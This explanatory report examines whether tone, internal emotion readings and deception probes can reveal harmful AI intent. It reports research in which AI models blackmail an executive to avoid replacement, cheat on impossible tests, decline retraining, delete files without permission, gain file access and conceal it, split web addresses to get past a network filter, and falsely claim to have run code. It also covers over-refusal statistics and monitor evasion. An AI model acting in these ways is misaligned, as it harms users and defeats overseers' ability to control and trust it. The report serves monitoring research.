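The base model calculates each probability by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in the answer. A positive score means the answer is more probable after the harmful description. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio like the one in Bayes' rule, but it uses the whole wording of the answer as the cue instead of one feature such as hostility.

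Amram also compared the model with the harmful wish to one that secretly wanted to become the user's closest friend. Both gave advice about a student who had done little work on a group assignment. The first suggested talking to the student privately and agreeing on a fair solution. The second suggested raising the issue politely with the whole team. With description B changed to match the secret friend, the first answer scored +0.7 and the second −1.4. If these are natural logarithms, the base model assigned the first answer about twice as much probability under the harmful description as under the friendly one, and the second about four times as much under the friendly one. Amram found it very hard to see any secret intention in such answers.

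One answer provides little evidence, so Amram added up the scores of answers to different questions:

Λ_total = Λ(x₁) + Λ(x₂) + … + Λ(x₃₀)

In one run comparing the secretly harmful model with the ordinary one, the AUC was 0.62 for a single answer, 0.82 for ten and 0.95 for thirty. This is roughly the increase expected from combining independent pieces of weak evidence. An AUC of 0.62 corresponds to a difference of d = 0.43 between the two models' average scores. Adding up 30 independent scores multiplies d by √30, to 2.37, and Φ(2.37/√2) is 0.95. Slips in tone can also add up across answers, but here the filters detected no consistent difference in tone.

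The method distinguished the secretly harmful model from the secretly friendly one with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4.1, so it detected more than whether a model had a secret. It also worked with a base model from another developer. Qwen's base model had an AUC of 0.82 on Olmo's answers, while Qwen's finished assistant had only 0.61, even though the assistant scored the answers using the exact hidden instructions.

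Amram suggests that base models from different developers are similar because they learn to predict similar text, while later training makes the finished assistants differ. A model told to hide a harmful wish might imitate the style of characters with such wishes in its original training text, and another base model could recognise that style. This explanation is speculative, and the experiments didn't show which features of the wording carried the signal.

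### Limits of the likelihood method

On 12 prompts that made harm easy, such as one from a user who promised to follow any financial advice without checking it, the secretly harmful model and the ordinary model both gave harmful answers 5.8% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that tone can fail to reveal a harmful instruction. But because the secretly harmful model was no more harmful than the ordinary one, the experiment doesn't test whether a model would still sound ordinary while harming someone. Amram tested the method on only two families of small models.

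The auditor also has to guess the aim, at least roughly. One test replaced the description of a harmful wish with a vaguer statement that the assistant had a hidden intention and no opportunity to act on it. This statement still separated the secretly harmful model from the ordinary one, with an AUC of 0.95. But it also perfectly separated the owl-loving model from the ordinary one, even though the owl-loving model was supposed to show its love of owls. The vague statement seems mostly to detect that a model has received some special instruction.

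Auditors can't get around this by asking whether the assistant is simply helpful, harmless and honest. The base model scores that description as the best match for almost anything a finished assistant writes, so Amram had to leave it out when comparing several possible aims. In a test with six options, one of which was no hidden instruction, the method used thirty answers to choose and was right 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The LLM judges did no better than guessing. GPT-4.1 favoured "no instruction" for 91% of individual answers.

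The signal was also missing from some kinds of output. Amram had the models continue lists of numbers, a task from earlier research in which models passed on preferences through unrelated text. The base model distinguished an owl-loving model's lists from a train-loving model's with an AUC of 0.96, but the AUC was only 0.52 for the secretly harmful and secretly friendly models. The method may therefore work on a model's advice but not on its other output.

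Even where the method ranks models well, an auditor still needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Amram found that the scores overstate the evidence, so an auditor who took them literally would be too confident. The auditor can correct the scores by collecting answers from the audited model under each possible instruction, but corrections from a different model or pair of aims don't carry over.

The largest open question is whether the method would work if the aim came from training instead of an instruction. Amram trained new copies of Olmo on the filtered answers and tested them without any hidden instruction. Some copies were trained on the secretly harmful model's answers and others on the ordinary model's. The base model distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.94, while the LLM judges reached at most 0.54. The signal survived training, but the copies trained on the secretly harmful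 model's answers were no more harmful than the others, so it isn't clear that they acquired the aim. Amram also cites Lamerton and Roger (2026), who studied a model trained to have a narrow secret loyalty. Audits that relied on the model's outputs largely failed to find the loyalty, even when the auditors also generated text from its base model.

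## Do internal measures of emotion work better than tone?

Measuring emotion-related activity inside a model can reveal pressure to cheat that doesn't show in its text. But whether the emotion is positive or negative doesn't reliably indicate danger. Activity related to desperation made cheating more likely in one Claude model, while activity related to peacefulness made destructive actions more likely in another. Measures aimed at deception itself are more relevant, but the best results so far come from small models and simple lies.

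Internal measures are appealing because an adversary can choose its words much more easily than its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. In Spence's terms, tone is a signal, while activations are closer to an index, though training can change them. Unlike the base-model likelihood method, which needs only a model's answers, these measures require access to the model's internals. For a closed model such as Claude, mostly only the developer can use them.

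### How Anthropic found emotion vectors

An emotion vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to an emotion concept such as "desperate" or "calm". Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted 171 of them from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character felt a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If m(e) is the average for emotion e and m is the average across all the emotions, the vector is:

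v(e) = m(e) − m

The subtraction removes whatever the stories share regardless of emotion. The researchers also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text. Each reading measures how far the model's current activations extend along a vector.

These readings reflect more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling "really great" after taking Tylenol and wants help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised only the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" rose, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The vectors also represent valence well, since the main direction along which they differ correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

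An internal emotion reading describes the emotion most relevant to the text at that point, not a lasting mood, and the emotion may belong to someone other than the model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the reading for "desperate" rose when the model read emails in which an executive begged a colleague to keep an affair secret. A monitor would have to distinguish such cases from ones that concern the model's own next action. The token just before the model's answer is a promising place to look. In a test with eight prompts, readings there had a correlation of 0.87 with readings during the answer, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

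### Steering towards blackmail

A high reading might accompany bad behaviour without causing it. To test for a causal effect, Sofroniew and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes:

h_new = h + s × N × v/|v|

Here h is the vector of activations at one point in the model, N is its typical length, and s is the strength. When s = 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as a typical h. A negative s pushes the activations away from the emotion.

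In one experiment, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic reports that the released model rarely resorts to blackmail. In another, the model had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. It could pass the tests only by cheating with a shortcut, which worked because the test lists happened to follow a pattern. The table shows the results Sofroniew and colleagues report for a steering strength of 0.05.

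| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The 22% comes from one scenario in the full paper, although Anthropic's summary attributes it to a suite of scenarios.

Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so an emotion's effect doesn't depend simply on whether it is positive or negative. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. Moderate steering towards "angry" also increased it, but stronger steering reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and could no longer threaten to reveal it. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. The model blackmailed less in those cases because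 it did a different kind of harm, which doesn't mean it behaved better.

Steering often changed the model's reasoning in obvious ways. In one run steered away from "calm", the model wrote, "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." The message to the victim could still sound professional. In one transcript, Alex's email mentioned the executive's "situation" with a colleague and then proposed discussing "alternative approaches" to the new restrictions. The reading for "desperate" was high while the model decided to send it.

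### Cheating with and without outbursts

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested cheating on seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. When they raised the strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. The same change for "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%.

The two ways of increasing cheating affected the text differently. When the researchers steered away from "calm" on the list task, the model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and questioned in its text whether it was "supposed to CHEAT". It wrote a celebratory message when the tests passed. When they steered towards "desperate", one transcript in which the model cheated showed no clear sign of emotion. The model wrote that most of the tests used regularly spaced numbers, then produced a function that checked ten numbers and assumed the rest of the list followed the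 same pattern.

A monitor that looked for agitation would have caught the first run and missed the second, even though the model cheated in both. The internal measure of "desperate" could have flagged the second, although the researchers had induced the desperation themselves. Reading the code would also have worked, because a function that checks only ten numbers out of 100,000 is plainly not a general solution. The composed transcript shows that tone can fail, but it doesn't show that every monitor needs access to a model's activations.

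Readings from unsteered runs are better evidence about monitoring. In one such run on the list task, the reading for "desperate" rose after each failed attempt, stayed high while the model considered the shortcut, and fell once the tests passed. In the blackmail experiment, the researchers ran six versions of the prompt 50 times each. Versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher readings for "desperate" and lower ones for "calm", even before the model began to reason.

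Anthropic suggests that a spike in readings for desperation or panic could trigger closer scrutiny of a model's output. The same vector might help detect several kinds of misbehaviour, so developers wouldn't have to list them all in advance. But it also rises in harmless situations, such as when a model notices that it is using up its token budget during a long coding session. We can't use steering experiments to estimate how many false alarms such a monitor would raise, because they measure the effects of a high reading, not how often one occurs in ordinary use.

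### Positive emotions before destructive actions

Readings for positive emotions can also precede harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released to selected organisations in April, examines cases where an earlier version took destructive actions without permission while coding. Examples include deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete, overwriting another developer's work and changing a live database when asked a question about it.

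The researchers took real transcripts, cut them off just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there many times. Steering towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards negative ones such as frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects. In unsteered transcripts, readings for positive emotions were also higher, and those for negative emotions lower, just before destructive actions than at similar moments when the model stopped to think.

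Anthropic found these results "somewhat unexpected". It suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones lead it to deliberate first, much as people in a bad mood ruminate and feel less able to act. Deliberation generally reduced destructive actions, apparently because it made the risks more salient.

The table sets these results beside those for Sonnet 4.5.

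| Steering towards | Valence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | Negative | More blackmail and cheating |
| "Sad" | Negative | Less blackmail |
| Frustration, paranoia | Negative | Fewer destructive actions |
| "Happy" | Positive | Less blackmail |
| "Calm" | Positive | Less blackmail and cheating |
| "Peaceful", "relaxed" | Positive | More destructive actions |

Even near-synonyms had opposite effects, with "calm" reducing cheating and "peaceful" increasing destructive actions. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and behaviours differed, but they mean a monitor can't treat negative valence as a general warning sign.

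More accurate measurement wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a monitor measures valence perfectly, and the reading is negative before 60% of cheating attempts, 20% of destructive actions and 40% of harmless actions. A negative reading then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for cheating (60/40) and 0.5 for destructive actions (20/40). If the two kinds of harm are equally common, 40% of all harmful actions follow a negative reading, the same as for harmless ones. The overall likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the reading doesn't help distinguish harmful actions in general from harmless ones.

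A monitor could still watch for particular emotions in particular settings, such as desperation after repeated test failures. Its designer would have to know which harm to expect and how the monitored model's emotion readings relate to that harm. Monitoring emotions can be difficult even without a strategic adversary. The destructive actions were aggressive attempts to finish a user's task, and nothing suggests that the model was managing its emotion readings.

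### When the text and the readings disagree

Internal readings of emotion would add little if they only repeated what a reader could see in the text. Anthropic compared the two by asking Mythos Preview 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about the conversation ending. It took the internal readings from emotion vectors and had an LLM judge score the emotion expressed in the answers. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence, so the readings accounted for only about 3% to 21% of the variation in the judge's scores.

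A weak correlation could have an ordinary cause, since both measures contain errors and questions on a single subject may leave little variation to compare. It could also mean that the model was hiding something. But when only the internal readings detected strong negative emotion, the answer usually described an emotion without expressing it. In one answer, the model mentioned "something that functions like resistance" but added that it was not exactly distress. The judge gave this 1.2 out of 10, while the depression-related readings were two standard deviations above their average. The vectors may have been responding to the topic of the sentence.

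Anthropic also found activity related to "fake smiles" and hidden struggles in some answers. But in its main example the model was writing about not wanting to perform emotions it didn't feel, so the activity may simply reflect the topic.

In other cases, the text matched the readings. When a broken tool returned no output, Mythos Preview tried 847 times to get around the fault. The reading for "desperate" rose gradually, and the model wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate". Anthropic reports that negative emotion during repeated failure frequently appeared in both the text and the readings. Tone can therefore be a reasonable sign that a model is struggling when nothing has led it to hide this.

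### Emotions or situations?

Researchers disagree about what the vectors represent. Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply any subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds the evidence mixed even for that label, because the representations change a model's output but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in living things. Monitoring doesn't require resolving this disagreement, as long as the readings predict behaviour.

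*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises an objection that would matter to a monitor, arguing that the emotion vectors may track situations that people happen to describe in emotional language. A story about a desperate character is usually also about someone with few options and little time. A vector built from such stories could represent the desperation, the lack of options or both, and steering with it would change both.

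Several of the Mythos Preview results fit this explanation. Steering the model towards "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effects on deliberation and destructive actions. Peiris suggests that both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. In another case, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The reading for "desperate" rose during its attempts, fell when it settled for a trivial special case, and gave way to "hopeful" and "satisfied" as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris thinks the readings followed the change from having no way forward to having one, legitimate or not.

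The last example is weaker than Peiris suggests, because people are often satisfied with wrong answers too. Peiris also argues that if desperation drove the cheating, steering towards it should have made the text sound desperate. But a representation can affect what a model does without changing its wording. At one point Peiris writes that this steering changed the style of the output but not the outcome, which is the reverse of what Sofroniew and colleagues found. The broader point still holds, because extracting vectors from emotional stories can't by itself separate an emotion from the situations that usually produce it.

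Peiris proposes a test on two episodes in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview covered up what they had done. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code into a configuration file to gain access and made the code disable itself afterwards. In the other, the model accidentally found an answer during a search that it had been told not to look up. It submitted the answer without disclosing this and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion.

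Anthropic analysed both episodes with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that each ideally correspond to one concept. Features related to concealment or cheating were active. Peiris proposes taking emotion readings at the same points. If they stay flat while the concealment features are active, a monitor based on emotions would miss this behaviour. Peiris also proposes checking whether features related to cheating become active before "desperate" does, which would suggest that the desperation accompanies the cheating without causing it.

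If the emotion vectors stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against relying on them, at least for detecting concealment. Active readings would be less conclusive, because Peiris's hypothesis allows emotions and situations to overlap. Either way, two episodes are too few to estimate how often a monitor would succeed.

### Probes aimed at deception

A more direct approach is to look for deception itself, for example with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. *Rift* (Nyoma, June 2026) looked for internal activity that distinguishes a model's lies from its honest mistakes. If the two differ internally, a monitor could detect lies without access to the right answers.

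Nyoma's main measure is residual rank. A model's activations on a passage form a table, H, with one row per token. A standard decomposition finds the table's main directions and gives each a size, σ, from largest to smallest. The measure is the share of the total that lies outside the eight largest:

RR(H) = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

If the eight largest sizes make up 80% of the total, the residual rank is 0.2. A higher value means that a few directions summarise the activations less well, which Nyoma interprets as a sign of conflict between the model's knowledge and its output.

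The first experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Nyoma trained one copy to answer correctly unless a trigger appeared in the question, and another to give only wrong answers. The average residual rank was 0.165 when the first copy lied, 0.076 when it was honest and 0.077 when the second copy gave the same wrong answers. Giving wrong answers therefore didn't explain the difference. The trigger may explain part of it, because only the lying condition included one.

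Nyoma then tested three newer models of up to 7 billion parameters without retraining them. Each model answered the same questions twice, once honestly and once in a role-play that required false answers. The lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer in all 92 pairs. In a bluffing game where two of the models invented their own lies, residual rank correctly identified the lie in all 35 pairs. Telling the models to make their lies sound natural didn't help them avoid detection.

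These perfect scores overstate how well the method would work as a monitor, for several reasons:

- Nyoma's main test compares an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question, and the task is to say which is which. A real monitor usually has one answer and doesn't know whether it is a lie.
- Uncertainty can look like deception. In the smallest of the three models, honest mistakes averaged 0.208 and honest correct answers 0.176 when the questions differed. Lies and mistakes were easier to separate in the larger models.
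- The instructions to lie were longer than the plain questions, and longer texts tend to have a higher residual rank. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:" and still got 20 out of 20 pairs right. But repeated filler adds much less variety than real instructions do, so the padding may not have made the comparison fair.

Nyoma also trained an ordinary probe on lies about geography. It detected lies about science and history with an AUC of 1.0, but every lie followed the same role-play instructions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the instructions. When Nyoma changed both the kind of model and how it was prompted to lie, the average AUC was 0.82. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUC would catch only about 15% of lies at a threshold that falsely flags 1% of honest answers.

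Nyoma's deception probe separated lies from honest answers well under controlled conditions. However, adding its direction to the activations produced incoherent text instead of lies, and subtracting it never made a lying model tell the truth (each intervention succeeded in 0 of 8 attempts). Emotion vectors, by contrast, clearly change behaviour when researchers add them, but they don't reliably indicate whether the behaviour will be harmful.

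A feature that represents wrongdoing can also be a poor warning sign. Anthropic found that, in one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Steering moderately towards this feature made the model search less, because it recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Steering away from the feature also reduced the search, because the model didn't consider it in the first place. High activity can therefore mean that a model is about to either break a rule or refuse.

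### Monitoring newer Claude models

Anthropic has since used such probes on a much larger scale. Its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and awareness of being tested. Anthropic ran them on every transcript during most of the model's later training. A Claude model then sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

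Emotion probes led reviewers to some useful cases, though not always for the expected reason. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model found a reference solution in a project's history and used it without telling the user. A probe for "feeling anxious" flagged another in which a writer swore at the model over drafting errors. In its visible reasoning, the model called the criticisms "legitimate", but an internal reading described the user as manipulative and abusive.

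That description came from a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into short phrases. It can reveal a gap between a model's tone and its internal activity, but it can also produce phrases that the activations don't support. When an auditor asked Mythos 5 whether it would consent to retraining, the model calmly declined and ruled out sabotage, but the tool's phrases included "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warns against reading this as the model's real position, because the conversation was about autonomy and retraining, and the phrase may reflect associations with those topics. The model's behaviour showed no serious resistance.

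The tool is more convincing when its phrases match something a reviewer can check. Mythos 5 was once told not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. In its reasoning, it described the next step as checking whether the network was reachable, but its command split a web address into fragments that the filter wouldn't recognise. The tool described this as a trick to get past the filter, and the command supports that reading.

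Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a similar example from an early snapshot. The model couldn't run code but told a user that one version of a game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. The tool's phrases indicated that the model had never run the test. Anthropic had mostly applied the tool to transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so these examples show what the tool can find but not how often it misses problems or raises false alarms.

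Internal emotion readings only loosely match what models report. When Anthropic compared Mythos 5's readings with the model's ratings of how it felt about its situation, the strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.4 in absolute value. Anthropic adds that the readings also respond to surface wording and context, and that comparing their size between models is less valid than comparing two kinds of prompt within one model. An alarm threshold chosen for one Claude model might therefore not suit the next.

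### Training a model to hide the signal

Anthropic warns that training away a model's emotional outbursts may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them, "a form of learned deception" that could spread to other behaviour. If training removed the capital letters and the talk of cheating from Sofroniew and colleagues' coding experiment, but not the tendency to cheat, the agitated runs would look like the composed one to a monitor. Google's analysis of silent shortcuts suggests that penalising a model's visible reasoning carries a similar risk.

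Training could also weaken the internal measures. If developers rewarded a model for low readings on a deception probe, it might become more honest, or its activations might change so that the probe no longer detected its lies. Anthropic never used probe scores as a direct training signal for Mythos 5. But it sometimes fixed problems in training that the probes had revealed, which could still favour problems the probes can't detect, though much more weakly.

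## When is tone still worth using, and how can dependence on it be measured?

Tone is most useful against harms that depend on hostility, such as harassment, and against people who make no effort to hide their intent. In these cases a hostile tone can be good evidence of harm, but a friendly one rarely shows that a message is safe. Developers can measure how much a detector depends on tone by giving it polite and hostile versions of both harmful and harmless messages and comparing how often it flags each version.

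### Where tone works well

Hostility is often part of the harm in harassment and threats. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested Perspective and four other commercial moderation services on collections of text in which half the items were hateful. The table shows Perspective's results on three of these collections. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, give the likelihood ratios of a flag and of no flag.

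| Texts | Hateful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long comments, explicit hate | 79.1% | 3.3% | 24.0 | 0.22 |
| Short posts, explicit hate | 79.4% | 42.3% | 1.9 | 0.36 |
| ToxiGen, implicit hate | 24.6% | 1.2% | 20.5 | 0.76 |

On the long comments, a flag multiplied the odds of hate by 24. That still isn't enough to justify removing comments automatically where hate is rare, because if one comment in a hundred were hateful, only about one flag in five would be correct. Ordinary moderation is also harder than this test, because the researchers kept only long comments on which all the labellers agreed.

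On ToxiGen, a flag was almost as informative, but Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful statements, so the absence of a flag was weak evidence that a statement was harmless. A platform could reasonably use such a tool to find messages that need attention, but not to decide which messages are safe.

These tools are also cheap enough for a platform to score every message. Perspective and OpenAI's service were free at the time, and Amazon charged $0.0001 per 100 characters, or about $100 for a million short messages. Catching naive adversaries automatically leaves moderators more time to investigate fraud.

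### A change from someone's usual tone

Tone can also be informative when it changes. In the Diplomacy games, betrayers became less polite as the attack approached, although their average politeness revealed little. A detector can look for such changes by comparing each message with the same person's earlier ones:

z = (x − m)/s

A message's tone can be compared with the sender's usual tone by calculating z = (x − m)/s, where x is the message's friendliness score, m is the sender's average score and s is the standard deviation of the sender's scores. In an invented example, messages in an office average 50 for friendliness, but one manager's messages average 30 with a standard deviation of 5. An email from the manager's account that scores 50 is ordinary for the office but has a z of 4 for the manager. Someone else may be using the account, which a phone call to the manager would confirm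 or rule out.

The change is enough to justify a call but not an accusation. If the manager's scores follow a bell curve, about 4.6% of genuine messages will have a z above 2 or below −2, or roughly two false alarms a day for someone who sends 40 messages a day. An impostor who has read the manager's old emails can also copy the manager's style.

People may read too much into missing tone cues. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Kumar and Jaidka (2026) held text-only group discussions with 25 users of the social network X. Participants drew conclusions when cues they expected, such as emoji, were missing, and they tended to interpret ambiguous posts negatively.

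### Dialects that sound hostile to outsiders

False alarms can be a serious problem, since Perspective flagged 42.3% of the harmless short posts in Hartmann and colleagues' test. These errors affect some groups of speakers more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, 95%.

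Sap and colleagues also trained a classifier on a widely used collection of labelled tweets. Among tweets that labellers had not marked as offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. At best, if the classifier caught every offensive tweet, a flag would multiply the odds that a tweet was offensive by 2.2 in the first group (100/46.3) and by 11 in the second (100/9.0). The groups are approximate because a program inferred each tweet's dialect from its words.

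Part of the bias came from the labellers. When crowd-workers rated tweets in African American English without further information, they answered 42.5% of the time that the tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when Sap and colleagues told them the likely dialect.

Tools that people still use have this problem. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that ToxicBert, the program that flagged the joking threat over the dishes, gave African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times higher on average than Standard American English. For "identity hate", the scores were 8.8 times higher. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in reward models, which matched human preferences 4% less accurately on African American texts and often scored the mainstream version higher.

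Larger language models are also biased towards standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The models favoured continuations in standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English, and double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the bias most strongly. The experiment didn't measure moderation, but a judge built on such a model could easily misclassify unfamiliar grammar as hostility.

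### Reclaimed slurs and counter-speech

Some harmless messages contain the same offensive words as hateful ones. Members of a group may use a slur among themselves with pride or affection, and people who object to hate often quote hateful messages, which researchers call counter-speech. *HateCheck*, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), is a set of test sentences for such cases. For example, it contrasts "We fought hard for queer rights" with a sentence that uses "queer" as an insult.

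Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) summarise the original results in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. Four models, including two commercial services, correctly judged between roughly 18% and 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. They handled harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. The models had apparently learned that swearing is often harmless, but not that the same is true of slurs.

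Sabadin and colleagues then ran *HateCheck* on five open systems, including three guard models (language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe). The table shows the English results. The harmless look-alikes include counter-speech, reclaimed slurs, swearing and simple mentions of a group. The implicit hate contains no slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC |
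|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

(The keyword list gives no scores, so its last figure is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of sentence.)

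The larger guard models are much better than the older methods at distinguishing hate from text that merely resembles it. PolyGuard has a very low miss rate partly because it also flags most of the harmless sentences. Individual human labellers averaged 99% accuracy on the English sentences, but this figure is inflated because the test kept only sentences on which most of them agreed.

The improvement was also uneven. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 63% of implicit hate in Arabic (AUC 0.59) and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters (AUC 0.54). All three guard models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, so social media posts are outside their intended task. The three researchers work for or advise a company that develops detectors based on behaviour, so they have an interest in showing that wording is a poor guide, but they used public test sets and released their code and results.

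In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems, plus Perspective, on 300 posts containing slurs, which members of the affected communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement with the community labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so current models may do better.

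Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google guard model, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average probability of a violation fell by 0.06 for derogatory posts as well as by 0.13 for reclaimed ones. The system had partly just become more lenient, so the better instructions helped less than the rise in F1 suggests.

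### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

AI models can make the same mistake when they decide which requests to refuse. XSTest, a prompt set introduced by Röttger and colleagues in 2023, combines 250 safe requests that contain alarming words with 200 unsafe ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. The alarming words concern danger rather than the speaker's feelings, but a model that refuses because of them is still judging the request by its wording.

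The next table shows how often four systems refused each kind of prompt. The first comes from *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) and the second from *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trained a model to refuse in a psychologically informed way. The last two come from *Safe Transformer* (2026), which added an explicit internal switch between answering and refusing.

| System | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
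|---|---|---|
| Model trained on a fixed refusal | 9.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B after *PsychoSafe* training | 3.6% | 17.0% |
| Model with the automatic switch | 68% | 99.5% |
| The same model without the switch | 5.2% | 42.0% |

Judging a model requires both columns. The *PsychoSafe* model refused the fewest safe prompts, but it also refused far fewer unsafe ones than the original Qwen3.5-27B, which refused 59%. The automatic switch stopped 99.5% of unsafe requests but also 68% of safe ones, so a refusal had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, compared with 8.1 for the same model without the switch.

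*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found a similar trade-off between models on its own set of prompts. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 handled safe prompts best but refused only 81.3% and 83.75% of unsafe ones. Qwen2-VL refused the largest share of both safe and unsafe prompts, including 90.85% of the unsafe ones. None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show how often those models refuse harmless requests.

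### Reading hostility behind politeness

A detector would depend less on surface tone if it could recognise when a polite remark is hostile. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *CEI* with 300 short scenarios in which a speaker's words may not match their feelings. In one kind, which they call strategic politeness, courtesy masks criticism or ill will, as in "That's certainly one approach." Seven language models read each scenario and chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight.

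The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The models' average accuracy was 25.5% for strategic politeness, 16.0% for passive aggression and 15.2% for sarcasm. Telling the models to reason step by step hardly changed their average accuracy.

Chun and colleagues compare the best model's 25% with a human figure of 54%, but the 54% is the share of scenarios in which exactly two of three labellers agreed. A closer comparison is how often individual labellers matched the final answer, which was 61% overall and 62% for strategic politeness. These rates somewhat overstate human performance, because each labeller's choice helped determine the final answer.

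The benchmark also understates some models' accuracy. It marks an answer wrong if the scoring program can't read it, which happened with 37.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. Gemini's accuracy was 13% overall but about 21% on the answers the program could read. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Naming the exact emotion is also harder than a moderator's task. In 34 of the 94 scenarios where all three labellers chose different emotions, they still agreed that the feeling was negative. A detector might similarly detect displeasure without distinguishing anger from disgust. But even a detector that identified every emotion correctly could miss a thief who feels no hostility towards the victim.

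### A test that crosses tone with act

Developers can measure a detector's dependence on tone with a test that varies tone and act separately. Suppose a polite email says, "Could you please pay the invoice into our new account? Thank you!" and a hostile version says, "Pay the damn invoice into our new account. Now." Both versions come from the real supplier in the harmless condition, and from an address that differs from the supplier's by one letter in the harmful condition. The detector receives the address along with the message, so it has enough information to tell the two senders apart.

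The table gives invented results for many such sets of four messages.

| Share of messages flagged | Polite | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20% | 90% |
| Harmless | 2% | 50% |

The average effect of each factor is the change in the flag rate when only that factor changes:

Effect of tone = [(90 − 20) + (50 − 2)]/2 = 59 percentage points

Effect of act = [(20 − 2) + (90 − 50)]/2 = 29 percentage points

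This detector responds about twice as strongly to a message's tone as to what the message does. It flags an angry but honest supplier 50% of the time and a polite thief 20% of the time.

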